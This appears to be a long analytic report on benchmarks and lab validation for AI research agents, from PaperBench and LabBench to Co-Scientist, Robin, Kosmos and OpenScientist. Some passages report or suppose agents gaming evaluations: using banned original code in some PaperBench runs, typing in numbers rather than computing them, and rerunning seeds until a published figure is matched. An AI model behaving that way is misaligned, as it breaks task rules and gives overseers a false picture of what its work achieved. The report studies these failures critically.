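Lu and colleagues tested The AI Scientist's reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR, treating the conference's decisions as correct. For comparison, they used a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another leading conference, in which two committees assessed the same papers independently. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to errors on good and bad papers:

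$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{(1 - \text{FPR}) + (1 - \text{FNR})}{2}$$

FPR is the share of rejected papers that the reviewer would accept, and FNR is the share of accepted papers that it would reject.

| | Human reviewers, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a paper that should be rejected (FPR) | 17% | 52% |
| Rejects a paper that should be accepted (FNR) | 52% | 17% |
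| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

The human and automated reviewers had the same balanced accuracy, but the humans rejected half of the good papers, while the automated reviewer accepted half of the bad ones. The automated reviewer is therefore a poor filter for a system that produces mostly weak papers. Suppose that 10 papers out of 100 deserve acceptance. The automated reviewer would accept about 8 of those and 47 of the other 90, so only 15% of the accepted papers would deserve it. Human error rates would raise that only to 24%.

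Tang and colleagues ran an automated reviewer from Stanford on FARS's papers. It gave a higher average score than the volunteers did, 5.0 compared with 3.2, but fewer high scores. Only 1.8% of the papers reached 6, compared with 11.4% with the volunteers. The automated reviewer also ranked FARS above six earlier systems, including The AI Scientist, which averaged 2.3, though some of those systems had only three papers in the comparison.

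AI reviewers seem particularly weak at judging novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviews focus on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviews do. *HindSight* (2026) compared AI judges' ratings of ideas with whether those ideas resembled influential papers that appeared later, and found that the judges overvalued ideas that merely sounded novel.

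### What acceptance shows

When reviewers accept a paper without knowing its source, they have judged from reading it that it meets the venue's usual standard. That is an achievement for an AI system, and the blinding ensures that reviewers weren't simply impressed that a machine wrote the paper. But reviewers rarely rerun the experiments, so acceptance doesn't show that the results are true, that the code does what the paper describes, or that the idea is new. To find out whether a result is correct, someone has to reproduce it or, in fields such as biology, confirm it in a laboratory.

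A single acceptance is also a noisy signal of quality. In the NeurIPS experiment, the two committees reached different decisions on 23% of papers. A developer who submits enough papers will eventually get one accepted, so the acceptance rate across all of a system's papers is more informative than its best result.

### The strain of volume

A steady supply of plausible papers also makes more work for the people who sort them. SocArXiv, a site where social scientists post papers before peer review, stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), said this was partly to relieve the moderators.

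arXiv, the main preprint site for physics, mathematics and computer science, is under greater pressure. The Decoder reported that it first tightened its rules for review and position papers in computer science, relying on outside peer review to filter them. In 2026 it announced one-year suspensions for authors who submit unchecked AI output. According to CERN Courier (2026), a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a model's instructions left in the text. Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The policy also can't catch a paper that has real references but a copied method.

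On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Under the limit, one submitter would need almost seven years to post all the papers FARS wrote in 17 days. But the rule doesn't limit the number of submitters, and submissions rose again in October, to 42,152.

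## Tests of carrying out and reproducing experiments

Reviewers usually judge an experiment from the paper that describes it. To measure experimental skill separately from writing, a grader has to run the code and compare the output with a known result. This is easiest in machine learning. Some biology tests instead cover the reasoning around an experiment, such as reading the data and deciding what to do next.

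### Rebuilding a published result

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests whether an agent, given a machine-learning paper, can reproduce its results. The 20 papers were all selected for special presentation at ICML 2024, a leading conference. The agent has to write all the code, including one script that runs every experiment. It can browse the web but may not use the original researchers' code.

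When the agent finishes, the graders copy its files to a fresh computer and run the script there. This lets them distinguish results that the code produced from numbers that the agent simply typed into a file. A language model then grades the work against a rubric arranged as a tree. The root is the paper's main contribution, the branches divide it into smaller and smaller parts, and each leaf is one requirement that the agent passes or fails. Some leaves require correct code, some require that an experiment ran, and some require that its result matches the paper. The score at any point $v$ above the leaves is the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

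$$S(v) = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, S(c)}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Here is a small invented tree for a paper with a main comparison and an ablation study, with the weights in brackets:

| Part of the paper | Correct code (1) | Experiment ran (1) | Result matches (2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison (3) | Pass | Pass | Fail | 50% |
| Ablation study (1) | Pass | Fail | Fail | 25% |

The total PaperBench score is (3 × 50% + 1 × 25%)/4, or about 44%, although the agent hasn't reproduced any results. Starace and colleagues deliberately give partial credit so that scores rise gradually as agents improve.

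The 20 rubric trees have 8,316 leaves in total. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors. Grading one attempt took tens of hours by hand and cost about $66 with the automated judge, o3-mini. The judge had an F1 score of 0.83 when measured against human grades, and random guessing had 0.49.

In CORE-Bench, a 2024 test, the agent gets a paper's original code and must use it to reproduce the results. The agent has to get someone else's software working, but it doesn't have to turn a written description into a program. An agent could therefore do well on CORE-Bench and badly on PaperBench.

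### The first scores

OpenAI tested six models on PaperBench, with up to 12 hours per attempt and three attempts per paper. Three of them also ran in a second harness, which told them to work in small steps and didn't let them stop early:

| Model | Basic harness | Harness without early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

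Changing the harness reversed the order of the top two models, so the scores in both columns depend on the harness as well as the model. In the basic harness, every model except Claude often stopped early, supposedly because it had finished or met a problem it couldn't solve.

Eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning tried to reproduce some of the same papers. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. This comparison favours the humans, because it uses their best attempts and they could use AI assistants. Their scores also show that 100% is very hard to reach. Even the original researchers' code wouldn't be expected to reach it, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs.

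These scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence of what agents can do now. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### A small model trained to replicate papers

Inherent, a London company founded by former Google DeepMind employees, describes a newer set of 310 tasks, called Replica, in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026). The tasks come from 100 papers on machine learning and on AI for science, in areas such as materials and weather forecasting. In each task, the agent has to reproduce one figure from a paper without seeing the original plot, with limited time and computation.

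Inherent used reinforcement learning on these tasks to train Faraday, an agent that runs on a 27-billion-parameter model. Faraday produced more faithful replications than the much larger Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in every category of paper. Those two models ran in their developers' own coding harnesses with reasoning effort set to extra high, but were still well short of solving all the tasks.

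According to IT之家's *小模型赢了GPT-5.5！这家初创公司有点东西* (2026), a Chinese news report drawing on a TechCrunch interview, Inherent also wants Faraday to learn "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth doing and how to design them. The company mainly rewards the agent for results, rather than teaching it the steps of research, because it hopes this approach will carry over to new discoveries. Its chief scientist, Edward Hughes, points out that many PhD students also start by replicating papers.

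The result is good evidence that training on experimental work helps, but weaker evidence that a small model is a better scientist than a large one. Faraday had practised this kind of task in this format, and the other models presumably hadn't. Inherent trained it only on the machine-learning papers and kept the science papers for testing, so it hadn't just memorised the tasks, but it could still have learned what scores well. Faraday also uses coding agents as tools, so the 27-billion-parameter model directs the work but doesn't necessarily do all of it.

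### The work OpenAI's researchers give to agents

Benchmarks use tasks that somebody has prepared in advance. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, instead measured how coding agents did on the work that the company's own researchers gave them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists these estimates of how often agents succeeded without human help:

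| Kind of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI estimates that from 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, which means running a trained model and delivering its output to users. A plausible reason is that monitoring mostly requires noticing that something has gone wrong, while serving code has to be both correct and fast, often on many machines. The estimates don't establish that this is the reason, and the two kinds of task may also differ in length.

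TechRadar's summary of Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the lower figure as agents failing 75% of complex inference coding tasks. That is a little harsh, because the 75% would include any agent that finished the task after one correction from a researcher.

OpenAI described its method in an earlier post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). Researchers used agents in their daily work rather than on a set list of test tasks, and an AI classifier judged afterwards whether the agents had succeeded. The classifier also sorted tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need. OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November comparison used an updated method, so some of these details may have changed.

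Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes can change the success rate a lot. If agents succeed on 46% of the tasks with clear outcomes, but a third of all tasks have unclear outcomes, the success rate for all tasks could be anywhere from 31% to 64%. Research probably has more unclear outcomes than ordinary programming, since it can take weeks to find out whether an analysis was right.

The choice of tasks is an even bigger problem for the comparison over time. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones. If routine tasks make up 20% of the work researchers give them at first and 60% later, the overall success rate rises from 22% to 46% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The figures could also understate the agents' improvement, because the September post found that researchers were handing over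 longer and more high-level tasks.

In September, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks that take four to eight hours only because the system gets human help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of that length had involved at least one human intervention.

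### Laboratory data and the next experiment

Agents can't do most biology in software, but they can interpret laboratory results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental data. Wet labs, where people work with biological samples, routinely produce failed experiments, ambiguous images and contradictory observations.

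Older benchmarks often use charts and images that researchers chose for their papers because they were clear. An agent that reads those well may still mistake a smudge on a gel for a real protein or explain away a failed control. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, and that models still fall short in some areas. BioBasicsBench doesn't test whether an agent can carry out an experiment.

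*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests whether agents can choose the next experiment, which is also different from interpreting one. Its 20 tasks come from the unpublished records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. Each task gives the agent the records that existed when the laboratory had to make a decision. The agent commits to a next step, which graders score against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. Biologists checked every task.

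GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while three other models scored between 18% and 30%. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. They seemed to have the knowledge they needed, because a one-sentence hint could bring it out. Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus about 35, so time spent deciding doesn't explain much of the difference between models.

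The 40% score may understate how often the agents made sensible choices, for two reasons. Each task has many criteria, so an agent can choose a sensible experiment and still miss some of the details. The laboratory's decision also may not have been the best one. If its scientists tested one drug candidate because they already had it in the freezer, an agent that proposed a better candidate would lose marks. Having several laboratories make each decision independently would show how much experts agree.

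### How experiments go wrong

An agent's code can run without errors and still implement the wrong method, as The AI Scientist's code sometimes did. For example, a program may be meant to train a model on one set of examples and test it on another, but the agent lets some test examples into the training set. The program still finishes, but it reports a misleadingly high score.

PaperBench can catch some of these mistakes because it grades the code and the result separately. Its judge doesn't look at the source code when grading whether a result matches, so a faulty method that happens to give the published number can pass that requirement. The method should still fail the requirement for correct code if the judge detects the fault, but the judge reads only the ten files it ranks as most relevant.

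Automatic tests miss problems in ordinary software too. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real programming tasks. The model's code passed the project maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but METR examined some of the work by hand and found none of it ready to use as it stood. The model is old, but the gap is relevant to any score based only on passing tests.

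The problem is harder with scientific software. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight cases. Agents could update old research programs and make them faster, but much of the human work moved from writing code to checking the results.

Agents can also tune a result to satisfy the grader. If a paper reports 84.2% accuracy, an agent that knows this can try random seeds until one gives 84.2%, then report only that run. The code is real and the number matches, but the agent hasn't shown that the method usually works that well. PaperBench makes this harder by hiding the rubric from the agent, but the agent can still read the target numbers in the paper. Replica goes further by removing the original plot.

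In 10 of 646 PaperBench runs (1.5%), the agent used banned material such as the original code, and those runs were given a score of zero. OpenAI found them by using software to search the logs for forbidden web addresses. The problem is small by this count, although the software could find only addresses on its list.

Over longer runs, agents have tended to lose track of the original aim. On PaperBench, o1 was ahead of the human experts at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly while they were still reading the paper. Its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. Starace and colleagues found that models wrote good plans with many steps but didn't carry them out, and that none planned well for the limited time. The agents' scripts ran for only 5.5 minutes on average, although the graders allowed 12 hours, which suggests that the agents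 rarely attempted the larger experiments.

OpenAI's newer figures are more encouraging on this point. If an agent had the same chance of going irretrievably wrong in every hour's worth of work, doubling the length of a task would square its success rate. With 46% success on tasks of about three hours, we would expect roughly 21% on tasks of about six hours:

$$0.46^2 \approx 0.21$$

The actual figure was 35%. Either agents now recover from many of their mistakes, or researchers hand over a long task only when it seems to suit an agent. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

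### Reproducing a result and finding a new one

When an agent reproduces a paper, the method is supposed to work and the approximate result is already known, so a different result is good reason to look for a bug. When an agent tests a new idea, a disappointing result could mean that either the idea or the code is wrong.

Suppose an idea has a probability $q$ of being right, and the agent carries out the experiment correctly with probability $c$. Suppose also that the experiment succeeds only if both are true. After a failure, the probability that the idea was right all along is

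$$P(\text{idea right} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{q(1-c)}{1-qc}$$

If a new idea has a 20% chance of being right and an agent carries out 90% of its experiments correctly, a failed experiment lowers that chance to 2.4%, which nearly rules the idea out. If the agent gets only half of its experiments right, the chance falls only to 11%, and somebody probably has to repeat the work. In a replication, the probability $q$ that the idea is right is close to 1, so a failure is almost always due to the agent's own mistake. Unreliable execution is therefore more damaging in new research than in replication, even when the experiments are equally difficult.

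Replication tests also use the published result as the correct answer. If a paper's main finding was a fluke, an agent loses marks for honestly failing to reproduce it and gains marks if it adjusts its settings until the numbers agree. Checking doubtful findings is one of the most useful purposes of replication, but these tests would need to include papers with known errors to measure how well agents do this.

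The biggest omission from these tests is choosing what to study. Owen (2026) answers "No" in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. OpenAI reports in its September post that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write.

Agents may be starting to contribute research ideas. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers criticised their agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over agents in ideas.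 These are opinions from inside one company, but they concern new results, which a replication score can't measure.

Physical experiments also depend on conditions that aren't recorded in the agent's files. If some battery cells were made with drier solvent and nobody recorded it, even correct analysis code can't adjust for the difference.

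## Findings confirmed in the laboratory

When an agent proposes a new use for a drug or a new biological mechanism, researchers have to test the idea on cells, tissue or patients. Developers have published several accounts of successful tests. Like case reports in medicine, these accounts describe a few results in detail but don't establish how often the agents' proposals hold up.

### Google's AI co-scientist

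Google's AI co-scientist, now called Co-Scientist, is a team of agents that run on Gemini models. A scientist gives it a research goal and any relevant evidence. Some agents write hypotheses and others criticise them. A tournament ranks the hypotheses by comparing them with one another, and agents refine the better ones and enter them again. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, which *Nature* published in May 2026, reports that the hypotheses kept scoring better in automated evaluations as the system used more computation. A better score doesn't make a hypothesis true, so researchers also tried the system on three biomedical problems.

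The first was acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might also work against it, and for synergistic pairs, which do more together than their separate effects would predict. By one common definition, if one drug kills 40% of cancer cells and another kills 50%, the pair should kill 70% (1 − 0.6 × 0.5), and it is synergistic if it kills clearly more. Some of the drugs and combinations it suggested worked on leukaemia cells in laboratory dishes.

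*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that this evidence supports only the claim that the system, guided by experts, produced candidates with some success in vitro. That seems right, because a dose that kills cancer cells in a dish may also kill healthy ones or be impossible to reach in a patient's blood.

The second problem was liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) grew organoids, tiny clusters of human liver cells that organise themselves somewhat like the real organ. The protein TGFβ makes the organoids scar, and a fluorescent label in the collagen-producing cells let the team measure the scarring under a microscope. The team asked Co-Scientist about epigenomic changes, which affect how cells use their genes without altering the DNA sequence. It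 suggested blocking three kinds of protein. For comparison, Gary Peltz, one of the researchers, chose two others after reading the literature.

| Target | Chosen by | Drugs tested | Less scarring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDACs | Co-Scientist | 1 | Yes |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | 3 | Yes, with all three |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | 1 | No, and the drug was toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | 1 | No |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | 1 | No |

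Co-Scientist's targets did better than Peltz's, but five targets are very few. If two of the five work, three picked at random will include both 30% of the time.

The HDAC drug, vorinostat, is promising partly because it is already an approved cancer treatment in the United States. But the researchers added each drug at the same time as the TGFβ, so their experiment shows that vorinostat can prevent scarring in organoids but didn't test whether it can remove scars a patient already has.

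### A question with a known answer

The third problem concerned cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that move between bacteria. They can make the protein shell of a virus but not the tail that a virus needs to get into a cell. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had found by experiment that cf-PICIs spread between species by taking tails from a variety of phages (viruses that infect bacteria). Before publishing this, they asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs spread between species. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding, according to *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*.

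Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* says the team had pondered the topic for over ten years, and the BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reports that the system answered in two days. These times aren't really comparable, because the scientists, unlike the system, had to work out what to ask and then do the experiments that established the answer.

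The BBC also reported that nobody had published the hypothesis. But according to a *New Scientist* passage quoted in a reader's comment on Slashdot's *Google's AI Co-Scientist Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days*, the team had published a paper in 2023 on how these elements steal phage tails, and that paper was among Co-Scientist's inputs. The researchers thought then that cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, but later discovered that they could also use tails floating outside it. The remaining step was therefore fairly small, and the system may have made it because it missed the apparent restriction that had held the researchers back. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces were already in print and the system had put them together.

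Putting scattered pieces together is valuable, but it is close to integrated reporting, the second stage, except that the conclusion wasn't yet in the literature. As with BrowseComp, the answer was already known, so checking the match needed no new experiment. Penadés and colleagues assessed the system's five highest-ranked hypotheses and found that some opened new lines of research in their laboratories. Those new lines may be a better test, because nobody knew the answers beforehand.

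### Robin and the eye-disease loop

Robin, from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, covers more of the research cycle, because it also analyses experimental results and uses them to make new proposals. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration (dry AMD), a major cause of blindness. People still did a lot of the work:

| Step | Robin | People |
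|---|---|---|
| Choose an approach | Reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten disease mechanisms and ranked laboratory tests for them | Named the disease |
| Choose drugs | Reviewed about 400 papers, then proposed and ranked 30 existing drugs | Took the top five candidates |
| First experiment | Outlined the test | Worked out the details, substituted one material and ran it |
| Analysis | Measured each candidate's effect | Uploaded the data and wrote the instructions |
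| Follow-up | Suggested measuring gene activity, then looked for changes | Sequenced the RNA and matched it to the genome |
| Second round | Proposed more drugs and analysed the results | Tested ten of the drugs |

Robin's approach was to help the cells that support the retina with phagocytosis, the process by which they swallow and digest debris. To rank the drugs, a language model compared them in pairs. The software then gave each drug a strength $s$ that fitted the results as well as possible under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model:

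$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

A drug with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in three out of four comparisons. Thirty drugs make 435 pairs, so the model judged a random 300 of them. On average, 7.25 of its top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten, compared with about 3.3 for random choices from 30. But when the experts saw the same pair again, they made the same choice only 61% of the time.

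In the first round, Y-27632, a compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased phagocytosis. Robin's next proposals included ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Ripasudil seemed to work even better than Y-27632.

Ripasudil increased phagocytosis in both analyses of the experiment, but the size of the effect is unclear. Phagocytosis was 7.5 times as high as in cells that received only the solvent according to Robin's analysis, but 1.75 times as high according to a human scientist's. Ghareeb and colleagues mention one extra step in the human analysis, subtracting background fluorescence, but the background was minimal, so this can't explain a fourfold difference. The comparison with Y-27632 is also uneven, because the cells received ripasudil at five times the concentration. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison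 would need tests at other doses.

The Robin paper's abstract calls ripasudil "a novel treatment" for dry AMD, which goes too far. The cells were exposed to the drug for four hours, and they took up fluorescent beads rather than the fragments of light-sensing cells that Robin had suggested. Part of the idea was also already published, since Robin's search had found a paper in which the ROCK inhibitor Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in retinal cells from human donors. Robin's new contribution was proposing ROCK inhibitors for dry AMD because of this effect.

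That one paper seems to have led Robin to its first successful drug, which then seems to have led it to the second. This fits the idea that agents need search and synthesis before they can do science, at least in biology, although testing Robin without its search tool would give stronger evidence. The team also found that Robin almost always used its tools in the same order, so they replaced the agent with a fixed program that was easier to run. Part of the scientific cycle may therefore need less flexibility than Shi and colleagues' description of automated science implies.

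### Kosmos and the accuracy of its statements

Kosmos comes from Edison Scientific, a company that shares several researchers with FutureHouse. Given a dataset and a goal, it works for up to 12 hours, running about 42,000 lines of code and reading 1,500 papers. Dozens of agents share their findings through a structured record called a world model. Kosmos doesn't run physical experiments, but Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues had scientists check its conclusions in unusual detail (*Kosmos*, 2025).

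The scientists assessed 102 statements from three reports. They couldn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had relied on, so they did their own analysis or literature search and marked each statement as supported or refuted. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Basis of the statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
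| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

One of Kosmos's projects shows why synthesis is harder. Researchers had put mice into a cool, torpor-like state that protects the brain from injury, and Kosmos received measurements of the chemicals in the mice's brains. Its analysis closely matched the researchers' own, which they hadn't yet published. Kosmos then concluded that the brain cells were recycling old building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. That could well be true, but the data recorded only how much of each chemical was present, not how fast the cells were making or using it, so Mitchener and colleagues say the claim about new production isn't definitive.

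Kosmos was about equally accurate at looking things up in the literature, which belongs to the first stage, and at analysing new data, which belongs to the third. It was much less accurate at synthesis, the core of the second stage. These results don't fit neatly with the idea that each stage is harder than the last. Ease of checking explains them better, because researchers can reread a paper or rerun an analysis but have no comparable test for an interpretation.

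The 85.5% figure measures how often calculations were correct, not how often automated science makes discoveries. Most discoveries are interpretations, so the synthesis figure is more relevant. It is also the least certain, because it is based on only 19 statements, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

Mitchener and colleagues also present seven discoveries. Three match existing findings that Kosmos hadn't seen during its runs, and four are new. A domain expert corroborated each one with a separate analysis, which protects well against coding errors but less well against a misleading dataset.

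### OpenScientist

OpenScientist is a free, open-source system that does similar work with biomedical data. Roberts, Abrams and colleagues evaluated it in five case studies in *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (*Nature Medicine*, November 2026). In the first four, OpenScientist measured how well blood tests detect signs of Alzheimer's disease, predicted survival from blood proteins, proposed how the protein tau affects the acidity of cells' recycling compartments, and generated hypotheses about the blood cancer multiple myeloma. In the fifth, its analysis of protein data agreed with an independent human analysis in a blinded comparison whose plan was fixed in advance.

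The survival model also worked on a hidden evaluation cohort, a group of people whose data the system hadn't seen. This matters because a model with many proteins to choose from can easily find patterns that exist only in the people used to build it. The standard measure is the concordance index:

$$C = \frac{\text{pairs in which the person with the higher predicted risk died first}}{\text{pairs in which we know who died first}}$$

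An earlier version of *OpenScientist* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.796 on held-out data, compared with 0.615 for a model that used only age and sex and 0.5 for guessing. That score ranked third among published models tested on the same dataset.

The earlier version also reports errors. The researchers ran the Alzheimer's analysis ten times while they improved their instructions. In some runs, OpenScientist read blank cells as zeros, so people with no brain scan counted as having a clear one. It also treated duplicate records as separate people. The final run agreed with the human analysis, but a user without that analysis for comparison might have accepted an earlier run. In the tau study, the proposed mechanism included a gene whose activity had changed by only about 1%, because the change was statistically significant. That mechanism still needs an experimental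 test.

For myeloma, the team had OpenScientist test four of its own hypotheses on data from other patients. They also gave it a copy of the data with the disease-stage labels shuffled, which should have removed any real pattern. OpenScientist rejected one hypothesis, that the decisive change comes when an early precursor of the disease progresses to the next stage. In the real data, 268 genes changed at that point, while 615 had already changed between healthy cells and the precursor.

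It is a good sign that the agent rejected its own idea, but the shuffled data showed the same pattern, with 27 and 112 genes. Roberts and colleagues interpret the pattern as a biological insight, but because it also appears in shuffled data, it could instead come from something unrelated to the disease, such as the sizes of the groups. They acknowledge that some hypotheses kept statistical support in randomised data, and the *Nature Medicine* paper describes the signal in the randomised controls as weaker, not absent.

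### The missing denominator

Robin's results are strong evidence that a language model can choose a drug, analyse an experiment and use the result to choose another drug, but one success doesn't show how often this works. For that, we would need to know how many hypotheses the system proposed, how many of them people chose to test, and how many of those failed.

The liver study gives the most complete count, with three targets proposed, three tested and two successful. Robin's count is less complete. The team tested five of the 30 candidates in the first round and ten drugs in the second. Those rounds seem to account for 16 compounds, but the list of doses has 21. Robin also generated hypotheses for ten other diseases. Ghareeb and colleagues offer these as evidence of its breadth but report no experiments on them.

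The count matters because some tests succeed by luck. If a fraction $b$ of sensibly chosen drugs would pass a test anyway, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent tests is

$$1 - (1-b)^n$$

With $b = 0.1$ and $n = 15$, this is 79%. In that case, Robin could have reported a success even if its rankings were worthless. I have no evidence that $b$ is actually 0.1, and the only way to learn its value is to test drugs that Robin didn't choose.

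 Guan and colleagues at least had Peltz's two targets for comparison.

If scientists discard weak proposals before testing, the success rate measures their judgement as well as the system's. Robin's first round mostly avoided this problem because the team simply took the top five candidates.

Successes are also easier to publish in journals than failures. In a test described by epocrates, a medical reference service, the biomedical agent Biomni designed a complete protocol for cloning DNA for a gene-editing task. Researchers followed the protocol exactly and it worked on the first attempt, though Biomni's developers note that this was one demonstration and not a systematic benchmark. Technology Networks' *AI Co-Scientist Created To Accelerate Biomedical Research* reports that more than 10,000 labs use a prototype of Biomni. With that many users, some striking successes are likely even if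 most attempts fail.

More such reports will probably follow. Ai2 announced in August 2026 that its AutoDiscovery system had helped researchers find and validate an immune signal in a type of breast cancer, and Google DeepMind (2026) is opening Co-Scientist to individual researchers. Readers will learn little about the success rate from each new success unless users also report what didn't work. Roberts and colleagues set a useful precedent in the earlier version of their paper, which summarises every query from the testing period and explains how they selected the featured cases.

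A proper trial would mix hypotheses from an agent, from experts and from a simple method such as random choice, hide their origin from the laboratory, and count every result. It would have to be large. For the usual standards of statistical certainty, the number of hypotheses needed from each source is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}{\delta^2}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average success rate and $\delta$ the difference to detect. Distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 10% one takes about 200 hypotheses from each source, or 400 for a comparison of just two.

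### Why experiments limit the loop

A computer could check four hundred proofs quickly, but biological experiments have to wait for cells to grow. The retinal cells in Robin's experiments had to cover the dish and then mature for another seven days before a four-hour test. Guan and colleagues added drugs to their organoids on day 13 and followed some of the organoids until day 31. At a month per round, an agent that waits for each result before making its next proposal gets about twelve rounds a year. Testing many drugs at once produces more data per round but doesn't give the agent more chances to learn from its mistakes.

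The results are also noisy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed drugs really work, and a test passes 80% of those and 10% of the useless ones. The test will pass 40 good drugs and 95 useless ones, so only about 30% of the apparent successes will be real. Repeating the test on the 135 that passed raises this to about 77%, but takes more time and material. The repeat helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first test's. If beads are a poor substitute for real debris, every repeat with beads will have the same fault.

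Even an accurate laboratory result is limited evidence of whether a drug works. A drug that fails in a dish might have worked at another dose or over a longer period, and a drug that works in a dish might do nothing in a patient. Guan and colleagues note that many treatments for liver fibrosis looked promising in preclinical studies but failed in clinical trials because they were unsafe or didn't work. Tests in animals and then in people are more informative, but they are also slower and more expensive.

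Agents lower the cost of generating hypotheses, but not the cost of most tests. OpenScientist typically costs less than $10 per run, so a laboratory can collect far more hypotheses than it can test, and choosing which to pursue matters more. Zitnik and colleagues describe the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal", and propose that scientists choose the experiments while AI keeps a record linking each result to its hypothesis. If that record included failures, it would also supply the missing total of hypotheses tested, which is needed to calculate a success rate.

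## Mathematical results confirmed by computer-checked proof

A computer can check a mathematical result without lab experiments or expert judgment. AI systems have made many new discoveries in mathematics, but one early report of success was wrong.

In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave ChatGPT a problem by Paul Erdős, and it replied that a solution had already been published. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used the model, GPT-5, to find published solutions to nine more. Sellke posted that the problems were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. But Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because "open" meant only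 that Bloom didn't know of a solution. The Decoder reported that Weil deleted his post.

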